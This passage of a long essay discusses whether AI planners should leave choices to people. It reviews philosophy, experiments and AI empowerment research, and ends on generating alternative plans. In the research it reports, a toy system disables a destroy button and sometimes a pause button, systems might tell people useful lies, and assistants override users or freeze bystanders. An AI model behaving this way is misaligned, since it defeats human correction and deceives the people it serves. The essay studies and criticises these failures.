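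Raz's account fits individuals better than the public as a whole. His critics have long said that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled, and Raz considers whether consent or identifying with one's community could create one. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that sound outcomes can never fully explain democratic authority. If he is right, the planner could satisfy the normal justification thesis for each citizen and still have no right to govern them collectively.

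In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill imagines a nearly perfect planner for a whole country. He is responding to a common claim of his day, that despotism would be the best form of government if a good despot could be guaranteed. Mill points out that the despot would also have to be all-seeing, with detailed and correct information about every branch of administration in every district. He grants all this for the sake of argument, and says the result would be one man of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people".

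Mill thinks that few people will bother to think about public affairs if their thinking can have no effect, and that people with nothing to do for their country stop caring about it. Nobody then has the spirit to resist a bad ruler, which is why Mill says Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius. A planner that stays perfect forever has no bad successor, so this danger does not arise. The apathy might still be a loss in itself. But whether it would set in is a question of fact, and Mill's evidence is poor because he relies on a sweeping contrast between free peoples and stagnant "Oriental" ones that reflects prejudice more than history.

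He has a better argument about a despot who allows a free press, local self-government and even elected councils, but keeps the final say. Sooner or later a majority will disagree with the despot, who must then either give way and become a constitutional king, or refuse and show his subjects that they hold their freedom "on sufferance".

The broad planner is a ruler of this kind. It lets the older woman choose her visits because it has foreseen that she will choose well, or that a poor choice will do her little harm. If it had foreseen a serious mistake, it would have decided for her. She may never notice, and may be perfectly happy, but she decides only with its permission. A critic can fairly ask what harm the arrangement does if the planner uses its power only for her good. Mill's reply is mostly about the effect on people's characters, which the broad planner could take into account.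 People who think living at another's discretion is wrong in itself have a reply that doesn't depend on any effect, but they have to explain why a power that never harms anyone is objectionable.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher adapts the political philosopher David Estlund's argument about rule by experts to algorithms. Estlund argues that even if public questions have correct answers that do not depend on how people reach them, and some group knows those answers better than everybody else, it does not follow that the group should rule. People may reasonably refuse to accept its claim to expertise, and being right does not entitle anybody to rule them. Danaher argues that public decisions lose legitimacy when people can neither take part in them nor follow the reasons for them, even if the results are good. He is pessimistic about the remedies, since rejecting algorithmic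 systems means giving up real benefits and attempts to keep people involved may not work. People might be able to follow a perfect planner's reasons, which would meet his complaint about understanding, but they would still have no part in the decision.

The assumption that public questions have correct answers is also open to doubt. Whether the later school start was a good plan, for example, depended on how much extra weight poorer families' gains received. The planner can predict exactly what each family would gain or lose, but if no weighting is correct until people settle on one, it cannot identify the correct one beforehand. Many utilitarians would disagree because they think everyone's gains and losses count equally, which would give the planner the correct weighting.

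In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that good results alone don't justify power, because those who hold it must also follow proper procedures and be the right people to hold it. Members of the community must be able to check both, so anyone who governs with algorithms owes them an explanation. The perfect planner guarantees good results, but not proper procedures or the right people in power.

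Lazar's demand also highlights a limit of the thought experiment, which assumes that the planner is always right. The people living under it would have only its record to judge by, so they could not tell a planner that will never fail from one that has not failed yet. They would have good reason to ask for explanations and a means of removing it, even if they in fact needed neither.

### The case against giving choice a value of its own

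Some people would ignore even a perfect adviser, and the philosopher Sarah Conly thinks a government may sometimes override their choices. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that people often choose badly by their own standards. A smoker may want a long life and still misjudge the risk or put off quitting. Because such errors are common and predictable, she would allow coercion, including a ban on cigarettes, under four conditions. The conduct must conflict with the person's own long-term aims, and the measure must work, have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and be more efficient than the alternatives. Gentler methods, such as warnings or a helpful default, leave the people who most need help free to carry on. Conly does not think such coercion is disrespectful, because in her view treating people as more rational than they are does not show them respect.

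Conly's case is much easier to make for a perfect planner, which would never misread people's aims or impose a ban that did not work. But her argument is about means, and leaves people to set their own ends. A planner that decided everything would also choose people's schooling, companions and reading, and so would shape the ends it was supposed to serve. Her argument therefore supports a powerful planner, but not one that decides everything.

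Welfarists hold that only how well people's lives go matters in itself, and that choice is valuable for its effects. People may learn from choosing or enjoy it, and they may resent having no choice. The broad planner includes these effects in its calculation. If an applicant is still better off without a particular choice, welfarists see no reason to regret its loss.

They can also explain why the perfect planner makes people uneasy. People's instincts about power come from rulers who made mistakes or served themselves. Even when told that the planner will do neither, people half expect it to fail them, much as they hesitate on a glass floor they know will hold. This is a fair point, but it casts doubt on every reaction to the example, including the feeling that nothing is missing. That is a reason for both sides to put less weight on the thought experiment.

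A stronger argument is that anyone who values choice for its own sake must sometimes accept a worse life for somebody. In home care, this could mean a fall that the planning system would have prevented. Many people will accept that if the woman who falls made the choice herself, but it is much harder to accept when an applicant falls because an official wanted to decide.

Even if a welfarist counts choosing as part of a good life, as Mill did, the disagreement is more than verbal when choices conflict. Suppose it takes a lot of staff time to respect one applicant's refusal to have a stranger wash her, and the same time would let two other applicants choose their carers. A planner that adds up the value of everybody's choices would overrule her, but somebody who thinks she has a right to refuse would not.

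The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would use AI to improve people's choices while leaving them free to refuse its recommendations. In *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* (2024), he describes "choice engines", software that recommends products to suit a particular person. A car buyer may look only at the price and ignore years of fuel bills, a cost to her future self that economists call an internality. A choice engine could show her the full cost or recommend a different car. Sunstein wants to keep a great deal of freedom of choice because people care about different things. He also warns that those who run the engines may be ill-informed or self-interested, and that the AI itself can be biased.

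None of these reasons applies to the perfect planner, which knows what each person cares about and has no interests of its own. This defence of choice therefore depends on people's doubts about the machine. Those doubts are well founded about every existing system, so the defence may be enough in practice, but it would weaken as the systems improved.

Sunstein argues in *Choosing Not to Choose* (2015) that some people would rather not decide, and that making them do so overrides a choice they have already made. This holds even for a perfect system. An applicant who asks the department to pick her roster is using her agency, particularly if she can take the decision back later. People can therefore stay in charge without making every decision, but somebody has to ask them which ones they want to make.

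### What people will pay to decide

Economists have tested whether people value deciding for its own sake by measuring how much they will give up to keep a decision. This is difficult because people may keep a decision only because they expect to choose better than someone else would.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed an experiment to separate the value of making a decision from the value of its result. One participant, the principal, could make a decision or delegate it to another, the agent. Whoever decided chose a project and how much effort to put into it. More effort cost more money but made success more likely. The principal also stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent in order to delegate. At that minimum, keeping the decision and delegating it should be equally attractive to her.

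Keeping the decision and delegating it each amounted to a lottery with known chances and payments. The researchers later showed the principals these lotteries without any decision attached and measured what certain sum each was worth to them. On average, the lottery for which principals had been willing to delegate was worth about 17 per cent more to them than the one they would have had by keeping the decision. A principal whose own option was worth 100 would therefore give up the decision only for something worth about 117. If principals had cared only about the payments, the two lotteries would have been worth the same to them.

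In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants could bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They separately reported how likely they thought each of them was to be right. Given those beliefs, they would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time, but they did so 64.9 per cent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to keep control. Simple overconfidence does not explain this, because the 56.4 per cent figure was based on participants' own estimates, which would already reflect any tendency to overrate themselves.

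A broad planner would count this preference as part of people's welfare. Suppose deciding is worth 15 per cent of the value of a good plan, or 1.5 on the earlier scale. If the planner can predict how often an applicant errs but not when, letting her decide is worth 10(1 − *e*) + 1.5, compared with 10 if it acts. It should leave the decision to her as long as she errs less than 15 per cent of the time. So even if a system never made mistakes, there would be a reason for it to let fairly reliable people choose. The 15 per cent figure is only an illustration, because the participants played for modest sums and the alternative to deciding was to let another person decide, not a machine.

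*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one task from each area. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all), the average was 2.40 for travel and 2.37 for communication, but 1.51 for mental health and emotional support. Across all areas, people chose to hand over the entire task in 15 per cent of answers and none of it in 16 per cent.

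Trust predicted these answers much better than the wish to do things oneself. With other factors held constant, people wanted 0.47 points more automation for each extra point of trust in the AI on a five-point scale, and 0.08 points less for each extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling. They did not want significantly less automation for tasks they thought affected their identity or long-term well-being. These results suggest that people would resist a system much less if they fully trusted it, although a one-time survey cannot show that trust causes the willingness to delegate.

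Wheeler and colleagues conclude from people's written comments that many want AI to do much of the work while they keep oversight or the final say. One respondent wanted an assistant to coordinate appointment times but ask before confirming any. However, only 9 per cent of the usable responses explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override, while 66 per cent asked for help or collaboration and 48 per cent asked for the AI to do the task itself. The researchers asked for comments only from people who wanted at least some AI involvement, so those most opposed to it could not explain why.

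Participants also said they would pay a median of $10, as a single payment, for an automated service. This is a price for having the AI do the task, so it is not comparable with the 8 to 15 per cent that people in the quiz gave up to keep control. The answers are weak evidence about older people facing a government funding decision, because the tasks were imaginary and mostly private, and 88 per cent of respondents described themselves as at least moderately knowledgeable about AI.

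Better data on what people would pay to choose for themselves would still leave open whether choosing matters apart from the result. People will pay to pick their own lottery numbers, and Conly could treat this control premium as another bias for the planner to correct. If people would pay little, that wouldn't prove that choice has no value. Mill describes people so used to conformity that they have no strong wishes of their own, and they would presumably pay nothing to decide. What people offer also depends on what they can afford.

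Moreover, the people who kept control in the laboratory paid for it themselves. When an official keeps control because he enjoys making decisions, the applicant may be the one who ends up worse off. So even if an applicant's willingness to pay for control is a reason to let her decide, the official's willingness is no reason to let him decide for her.

### What a person needs to govern herself

A system can leave a person every decision and still make it hard for her to govern her own life. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, identify two things that AI decision support can damage: competence, the ability to make informed judgements in a particular field, and authenticity, acting on values that are really one's own. They write about professionals who use these systems, but an applicant who relies on one to plan her care also needs both.

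Competence includes knowing when to rely on the system and when to question it. A radiologist can see when a patient's movement has made a scan unreliable, but AI systems seldom show when their output is unreliable. Buijsman and colleagues suggest warnings when a case differs from those in the system's training data, and ways to bring in facts it has missed. Their example is NarxCare, software that predicts whether a patient who asks for opioids may be addicted. Its records can include painkillers bought for a pet. A doctor who listens to the patient can discover this, but if she prescribes more than the system advises, she may be labelled an overprescriber and even lose her licence. So she needs the freedom to act on this information as well as the information itself.

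They also recommend giving people work of their own instead of having them check the machine's. In a Swedish breast-screening study they cite, one radiologist and an AI system examined the images separately, and the patient had further tests if either gave a warning. Together they found more cancers than the usual two radiologists, and the radiologist kept practising the whole skill of reading the images. They do not think every lost skill matters. For example, a programmer who writes less code unaided may not mind if she produces better programs with AI.

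Authenticity is harder to protect because people may not notice when they lose it. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants wrote about social media with the help of a language model that was biased for or against it. Both their posts and the views they gave afterwards moved towards the model's opinion. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30 per cent when it did not. Buijsman and colleagues conclude that a change in somebody's values can be authentic only if she can become aware of it, because otherwise she cannot ask whether it fits the person she wants to be. They recommend "positive friction", small interruptions that prompt people to reflect, but say that its effectiveness needs more testing.

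With a perfect planner, nobody would need to spot failures, but authenticity would matter even more. A system that aims to satisfy people's wishes can change their circumstances or change their wishes, and changing their wishes is often easier. For example, persuading the older woman that she likes short visits may take less effort than finding a carer for long ones. Afterwards she would say that she was content, and the planner would be right about what she wanted, but only because it had shaped her wishes.

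To rule this out, the planner would have to follow wishes she formed in a way she could notice and reject. She can form such wishes only by trying things, comparing them and sometimes turning them down. In home care, a department could let her try each arrangement for a week and say which she prefers before it shows her the system's recommendation.

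## Making human agency part of what the system pursues

A planning system would let an older woman try each care arrangement for a week only if that improved the measured outcome. Some researchers want to change this by making human agency part of the system's objective, and most of them start from the concept of empowerment.

### Empowerment as a channel

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They took the idea from communication theory, where a channel's capacity is the most information that can pass through it reliably. In their version a person's actions are the message and the later state of the world is what arrives at the other end. If the later state reveals a lot about what she did, her actions made a difference. Her empowerment in state *s* is

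E(*s*) = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

A is her action, or a sequence of actions, and S′ is the state some fixed number of steps later. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. H(S′) is the uncertainty about the later state when her action is unknown, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once her action is known. The difference is how much knowing her action reduces the uncertainty. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the actions available to her.

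Suppose four carers work in the woman's district. If the agency always sends the one she asks for, her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it ignores her request and sends whoever is free, her empowerment is 0, even though she may see all four carers in a month. Errors also reduce empowerment. With two carers, she has 1 bit if the agency always sends the one she asks for, but only about 0.53 bits if it sends the other one for one request in ten.

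The measure describes what she could do, so she can ask for the same carer every week and still have 2 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that the spread of actions that yields the maximum need not match how an agent behaves. Klyubin and colleagues fixed the whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead uses a version in which each action can depend on what has happened so far, which suits somebody who would change carers after a bad visit.

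### Assistants that try to empower

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment without guessing what she wanted. It added a multiple of her empowerment to the assistant's other objectives, such as avoiding collisions. In the paper's illustration, a robot controls several doors. One is too small for the person, and two others lead to the same place. Opening every door gives her no more empowerment than opening one door to each place she can reach.

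They first tested the idea in a gridworld, a simulated board divided into squares. A simulated person tried to reach a goal square, but blocks that only the assistant could move stood in her way. When blocks surrounded her on all four sides, an assistant that inferred her goal from two candidates succeeded every time if one of them was right. Its success rate fell to 50 per cent when every square was a candidate, and to 55 per cent when the true goal was missing from its short list. It sometimes pushed a block onto the real goal, and she then stood beside the block and gave it no further clues. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 for the assistant with the correct short list.

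Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a difficult game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing site. Each played 50 rounds with an ordinary software copilot and 50 with one that also received a bonus for empowerment. Because true empowerment takes too long to compute during play, Du and colleagues roughly approximated it by measuring how widely the lander's final positions varied across ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the one that received the bonus.

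Players rated their sense of control 4.7 out of 7 with the empowering copilot and 3.6 with the ordinary one, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked. Players' comments suggest the result was unclear because the copilot steadied the craft partly by taking over some of the sideways thrust, which gave people more control over the outcome but less over the thrusters. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground.

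The substitute measure also failed on larger problems. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with one that a neural network can learn from experience. The network learns to predict later states twice, once given the person's current action and once without it. The gap between the two predictions estimates how much her action matters, and its size is the assistant's reward. In the blocks task with two obstacles, the new assistant learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' but ended up performing about as well. On harder versions, with up to ten obstacles, the older assistant did worse than one that moved at random, and the new one did much better than both.

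They also tested the assistant in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the cramped layout, the new assistant scored 91, compared with 69 for one that moved at random, 39 for one that inferred the person's reward and 5 for the older empowerment method. In another layout, it waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one of its own, even though a second pot was nearly full. The partners in these tests were all simulated, so the Lunar Lander results remain the better evidence about people.

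Myers and colleagues changed the definition as well as the method. They measure "effective empowerment", which uses the actions that a person tends to take, because an assistant can observe those. This makes the measure practical, but it can give people with settled habits a low score, because mutual information cannot exceed the variety in their actions. A woman who always asks for the same carer shows no variety, so her request adds nothing to her effective empowerment, even if the agency honours it every time. Under Klyubin's definition, she keeps her 2 bits. A department that used the newer measure could conclude that its most contented clients had no agency to protect.

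The same researchers prove that raising effective empowerment also raises a guaranteed minimum for people's average reward, provided that the assistant looks far enough ahead, every state is reachable, and people's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states. The last condition is a large assumption, because it rules out knowing in advance that an applicant is more likely to want a bath than a visit at four in the morning.

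### A penalty for lost options

A system can satisfy people's wishes by changing them, as with the woman persuaded to like short visits. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) expect AI systems built to follow people's intentions to do this, and add that people can still feel in control after they have lost it. In their simulations, systems that could influence people's values drastically changed people's goals, even when that influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them.

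Mitelut and colleagues therefore want agency to have its own term, separate from reward. They list the goals that contribute to a person's well-being and use *f* for the worth of each goal to her, including how able she is to achieve it. Her agency is the sum of the *f* values. A plain sum would let a big gain in one goal justify the complete loss of another, so when a goal's value falls, they multiply its new value by a special weight. The system then picks the action with the highest total of reward and weighted agency, and the sum can include everyone the action affects.

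The formula does not quite work as intended. Suppose seeing friends and gardening are each worth 3 to the older woman, and a plan to move her into a flat would raise seeing friends to 7 and reduce gardening to 0. The unpenalised sum rises from 6 to 7, and the penalty leaves it at 7 because the weight multiplies gardening's remaining value, which is 0. The penalty therefore affects goals that shrink but not goals that disappear. Subtracting a multiple of each loss would work better. If the formula subtracted two more points for every point lost, the plan would score 7 − 6 = 1, compared with 6 for staying put.

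Even with that repair, somebody has to decide which goals promote well-being and how much weight to give each. Mitelut and colleagues expect AI systems to do more and more of this evaluation, because people will not be able to foresee the effects of the systems' actions. The system would then be judging its own influence on people.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to avoid guessing or ranking people's goals. Their objective counts how many possible goals each person could attain, whatever she actually wants. It draws partly on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. Heitzig and Potham build the objective in stages, and at most stages they state properties the measure should have and prove which formulas satisfy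 them.

A goal is any set of states in which the person has what she wants, such as having had a morning visit from a particular carer. Her capability C for that goal is 1 if she has already attained it. Otherwise, C is the average of her capability at the next step, multiplied by a discount γ slightly below 1. C is therefore the probability that she attains the goal, reduced for delay. If she is sure to succeed in three steps and γ is 0.99, C is about 0.97. The calculation uses a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, so an option that she would misunderstand adds little to C.

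**One person.** Her power, in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum runs over all her possible goals and ζ (zeta) is a number above 1 that favours reliability. With ζ = 2, four goals that she can attain for certain give log₂(4 × 1²) = 2 bits. Eight goals that she can attain at even odds give log₂(8 × 0.5²) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If ζ were 1, the two situations would tie at 2 bits.

Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 partly for its symmetry. If she can choose freely among eight carers, her power is 3 bits. If the agency draws one of the eight by lot whatever she does, each goal has a probability of one eighth, and her power is log₂(8 × 1/64) = −3 bits. If she has a fixed carer whom she cannot change, it is 0. The measure ranks an outcome decided by chance below having no choice at all, which not everyone would accept.

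The system combines everybody's power by the formula P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where I is each person's power in bits and ξ (xi) sets how strongly the system protects those with little. With ξ = 1 and two applicants, P is 1 if both have 2 bits. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, P is about −0.09, although the total is the same. Heitzig and Potham prove that at ξ = 1, giving one applicant any number of new choices can't make up for taking away the last either-or choice of another who started with the same power. At ξ = 3, this is true even if seven such applicants gain new choices.

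The system then adds up people's power across future moments, giving less weight to later moments and extra weight to those when people have little power. It also averages over the ways events might turn out and marks down plans with uncertain results. The total is L, the long-term power of everyone together.

The system chooses among plans at random, picking each with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power expected from that plan and β sets how strongly the system favors plans with higher Q. If one plan offers one bit more than another and β is 3, the system picks the better plan eight times as often. Heitzig and Potham prefer this to strict maximization because their measure almost certainly misses some aspects of power, which a strict maximizer might sacrifice. In public administration, however, one applicant in nine would get the worse of these two plans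 by chance, and she could fairly ask why.

### Menus, confirmations and promises

Heitzig and Potham then work out how such a system would behave. Their formal results concern toy models with a few states and usually one person, in which the system already has a correct description of how the world works. They have not tested the objective on people, and they leave methods for estimating it in large environments to a later paper.

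In one model, the system decides how many options to put on a menu for a person who makes more mistakes as the menu grows. The best number of options is therefore about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where *b* measures how reliably she chooses. With *b* = 2 and ζ = 2, that is about six. An empowerment-maximizing system would instead offer as many options as possible.

The resulting menu may be harder to choose from than Heitzig and Potham suggest when they describe it as large but not overwhelming. In the same model, the applicant gets the option she meant to pick 88 per cent of the time from a menu of two, but only 60 per cent of the time from the menu of six. The best menu is longer for more reliable people, and with ζ = 2 it always grows until they pick correctly only a little more than half the time. A department that wanted fewer mistakes would need a higher ζ or a shorter list, and it would have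 to find out from real applicants how fast errors rise as the list grows.

Another model concerns confirmation. A person wants the system to do A or B but gives the wrong order with probability ε (epsilon). The system can require *k* matching orders in a row before it acts, starting again if they don't match. When she errs 10 per cent of the time and γ is 0.99, the best *k* is 2, which means asking her to confirm once. The formula gives her a capability for either goal of 0.891 if the system obeys at once, 0.964 with one confirmation and 0.958 with two. One confirmation catches most slips, and the added delay and mistaken refusals from a second outweigh the benefit of catching more.

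This result depends on the slips being independent. An official who has misread a case will usually confirm the mistake when asked again. If he always did, asking again would lower the figure from 0.891 to 0.882, because it would add a delay without catching any errors. The result supports a confirmation step for catching accidental button presses, but it gives little reason to expect that such a step would reduce automation bias.

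The system also gains by making binding promises about what it will do, since people can plan better when they know how it will respond. In a previous paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) built this in by having the system assume that people expect the worst of anything it has not ruled out. They admit that the assumption is unrealistic, but they use it to give the system a reason to rule things out. For an applicant, the equivalent might be a guarantee that she can try short visits for a week without losing the long ones.

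### A pause button, a destroy button and useful lies

The same objective gives a system reasons to resist some kinds of human control. In one toy model, a person has more power when the system is running than when it is not. The system decides whether to enable each of two buttons. One pauses the system until she presses it again, and the other destroys it permanently. Each working button gives her another choice, which adds to her power. But she loses the system's help temporarily if she pauses it and permanently if she destroys it.

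For most settings of the model, the system leaves the pause button working and disables the destroy button. It also disables the pause button if it predicts that she will press it too often, or if she depends too much on the system. In one simulation, she had 100 bits of power with the system and 90 without it. The system left the pause button working only if it predicted that she would press it less than about one time in eleven.

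In the off-switch game, a person's decision to stop the system was evidence that its plan was bad. Here that decision provides no such evidence, because the system treats her button presses as a habit with a known frequency and assumes with certainty that she is better off with its help. If that assumption is wrong, pressing the button cannot correct it. Dependence makes the problem worse, because once a department has dismissed the staff who used to assess applicants by hand, people have less power without the software, and the objective then favours fewer pauses.

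Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume it has a small chance of breaking down or turning against people, which would discourage it from letting people depend on it. They also say it is unclear whether the system's resistance is undesirable, since it resists only when doing so increases human power as measured by its objective. This defence is weak because a flaw in that measure would be one of the best reasons to destroy the system.

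They acknowledge another problem, though they don't analyse it formally. The system might give people false beliefs about each other if those beliefs would let them achieve more than true ones. Suppose two neighbours could share a carer and get longer visits, but each will join only if the other already has. If the system told each of them that the other had joined, it would be lying, but both would end up with more options. They propose penalising the system for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system itself predicts. The penalty would have to outweigh whatever the lie could gain, because the system would still lie if the gain were larger.

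### The person nobody asked the system to help

An assistant that empowers one person can take options away from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that her colleagues can no longer organise their own work. This can happen even if the software has no information about them.

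To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues placed an assistant, its user and a bystander on a five-by-five board with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to maximize the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. In each of 400 layouts, 100 for each level of the assistant's abilities, they compared the bystander's effective empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. They then counted the layouts in which the assistant had reduced it.

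| What the assistant could do | Harm when maximizing the user's empowerment | Harm when inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The range of 27 to 96 per cent therefore covers two different objectives. Maximizing empowerment harmed bystanders less often than inferring goals in every row, but the difference was statistically clear only for the two more capable assistants. When the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, the one that inferred goals froze it whenever it moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that this assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so there was less reason to freeze it.

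The percentages measure how often the bystander lost something, not how much. They also depend on the comparison with a random assistant. In some layouts the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left the box where it was because moving it would not help the user. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so these cases count as harm, although the bystander would have been just as stuck with no assistant at all. In other layouts the assistant caused the harm directly, for example by stopping on the bystander's goal. Public agencies have duties to everyone on a waiting list, so for them even leaving the bystander trapped would be a failure.

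An obvious answer is to count the bystander too. In a further 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. The ordinary empowerment assistant had harmed the bystander in 106 of these layouts. The new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user did significantly worse at reaching her goals. A simple sum also lets one person's gain offset another's loss, which Heitzig and Potham's formula restricts. No formula can increase the number of carers, so if two applicants both want the only morning visit, a system can only share the choice between them or move it from one to the other.

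### When one choice matters more than sixteen others

Heitzig and Potham require that a person's power depend only on how attainable her goals are, not on what they are. Suppose one home-care plan lets the older woman pick any of sixteen dinners but sends one of two carers at random to wash her. Another serves a fixed dinner and lets her choose the carer. With ζ = 2, and each dinner and each carer counted as a goal, the first plan scores 16 + 2 × 0.25 = 16.5 and the second scores 1 + 2 = 3. Taking the logarithm gives about 4.0 and 1.6 bits. The system would therefore strongly favour the first plan, although most people in her position would surely rather choose the carer.

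The count also depends on how finely someone divides the goals. If the kitchen lists each dinner with and without gravy, she gains nearly another bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a poor or manipulated list of goals could distort the measure, and they offer a version that treats every possible state of the world as a goal. This version needs no separate list, but its result depends on how finely the builders divide the states. A department that wanted to look generous could raise its score by describing trivial options in more detail.

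A more serious problem is that some of the things people want most involve giving up options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that has a child and then has far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. The family would not want an assistant to prevent the birth to preserve those choices. The hovering lander had the same flaw, since it kept the player's options open by preventing what she was trying to do. An older woman who decides to sell her house and move in with her sister gives up many options, but she may be exercising more agency than she has in years.

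Heitzig and Potham suggest giving more weight to goals the person is more likely to have, instead of counting all goals equally, and updating the weights as the system learns about her. This would help. In the example, the choice of carer outweighs the choice of dinner once each carer counts for more than ten times as much as each dinner. But counting goals was appealing because nobody had to know what people want. As the weights become more accurate, the system goes back to inferring preferences, which brings back the problems of wrong models and premature certainty. Weighting goals by likelihood can also undervalue important ones, since she wants dinner every day but may want to refuse a particular carer only once.

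So a count of reachable goals seems a poor thing to maximize, at least for decisions where a few choices matter far more than the rest. It may work better as a limit. Heitzig and Potham describe a variant in which the system pursues some other aim, such as a particular person's wishes, but may take only actions that are not expected to reduce people's long-term power. A home-care department could set a cruder limit while still maximizing health within its budget. It could list a few choices, such as who washes an applicant and whether she stays in her own home, and reject any plan that takes them away from her. Somebody would have to draw up the list and defend it, but applicants could read it and complain about omissions, which they could hardly do with a sum over every state of the world.

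## Offering several good plans instead of one

A list of protected choices covers only those somebody thought of in advance. Planners have an older way to deal with considerations nobody wrote down. The software produces several good plans, and people choose among them.

### Why the best-scoring plan may be a poor one

In *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, Brill (1979) argued that planners were too optimistic about getting "the answer" from software that searches for the cheapest plan. Such models leave out important parts of a public decision, so the plan with the best score may be a poor one.

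Suppose a city needs a new bus depot. The cheapest plan costs 100 and puts the depot next to a row of houses, where the noise does harm worth 8 on the same scale. Another plan costs 103 and does harm worth 1. The planning software's model includes cost but not noise, so it ranks the first plan higher. With noise included, the totals are 108 and 104, so the second plan is better. If the software returns only its top-ranked plan, nobody at the city sees the second one.

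A veto doesn't solve this problem. In the off-switch game, a person could only accept or refuse the system's one plan. A councillor who knew about the noise would need to see the second plan, because refusing the first depot would otherwise leave the city without one.

The city could add noise to the model as an objective, if somebody thought of it. But Brill argued that even models with several objectives can miss the best plan. Analysts who use them usually discard every "inferior" plan, meaning one for which some other plan does at least as well on every modelled objective and better on at least one. Suppose the model counts carbon emissions as well as cost, and the depot by the houses emits 50 tonnes a year while the other emits 51. The plan with the other depot is inferior because it costs more and emits more, so no weighting of cost against emissions would select it. Yet it is still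 the better plan unless the extra tonne does harm worth more than 4.

Brill also pointed out that planning problems tend to have many local optima, which are plans that no small change would improve. Residents might accept one large depot or three small ones but dislike two medium ones. Software that improves a plan step by step could settle on the three small depots and never reach the large one. He therefore wanted planners to use models to produce alternatives, help people evaluate and develop them, and prompt people's own ideas.

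### Searching for plans that differ

Brill and two colleagues published a method of this kind in 1982 and illustrated it with a land-use problem. Planners now call the general approach "modelling to generate alternatives". A simple version has four steps:

1. Find the cheapest plan, *x*\*, and its cost, *f*(*x*\*).
2. Choose a margin ε, such as 5 per cent, and accept any plan *x* for which *f*(*x*) ≤ (1 + ε) *f*(*x*\*).
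3. Among the accepted plans, find the one that differs most from *x*\*.
4. Look for the plan that differs most from all those found so far, and repeat until there are enough to compare.

After the first step, the software stops minimising cost and instead makes the plans as different as it can while keeping each one within a cost limit. In the depot example the limit is 105, so the plan that costs 103 qualifies, though a margin of 2 per cent would have excluded it.

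The margin limits how much extra money people can spend, but not how much harm they can do by choosing badly. A depot that costs 105 and does harm worth 9 also qualifies, though its total of 114 is worse than the cheapest plan's. So the method helps only if the people choosing know something about the noise.

A search may also stop too soon. *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025), a study of ways to import fuels made with electricity, reports that many versions of the method produce only a handful of alternatives and may miss important ones. The study maps the whole set of plans within 10 per cent of the lowest cost. It finds the outer boundary of the set, then uses the fact that, in its model, any blend of two acceptable plans is also acceptable. If one plan builds mostly wind farms and another mostly solar farms, a planner can choose any mix of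 the two without a new search.

Combining parts of two good school timetables does not always produce another good one. The combined timetable may need far more buses than either original, because each bus has to finish at one school before it starts at the next. When choices are indivisible like this, planners have to find each alternative separately.

### How much freedom a small margin allows

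The method is useful only if the plans within the margin really differ. Suppose a region needs 100 units of electricity, and wind costs 1.00 per unit and solar 1.04. The cheapest plan is all wind, at 100, and all solar costs 104, so every mixture of the two falls within a 5 per cent margin. If solar cost 1.20, the region could use at most 25 units of it. A single recommendation of "all wind" in both cases would not show that the region has much more choice in the first.

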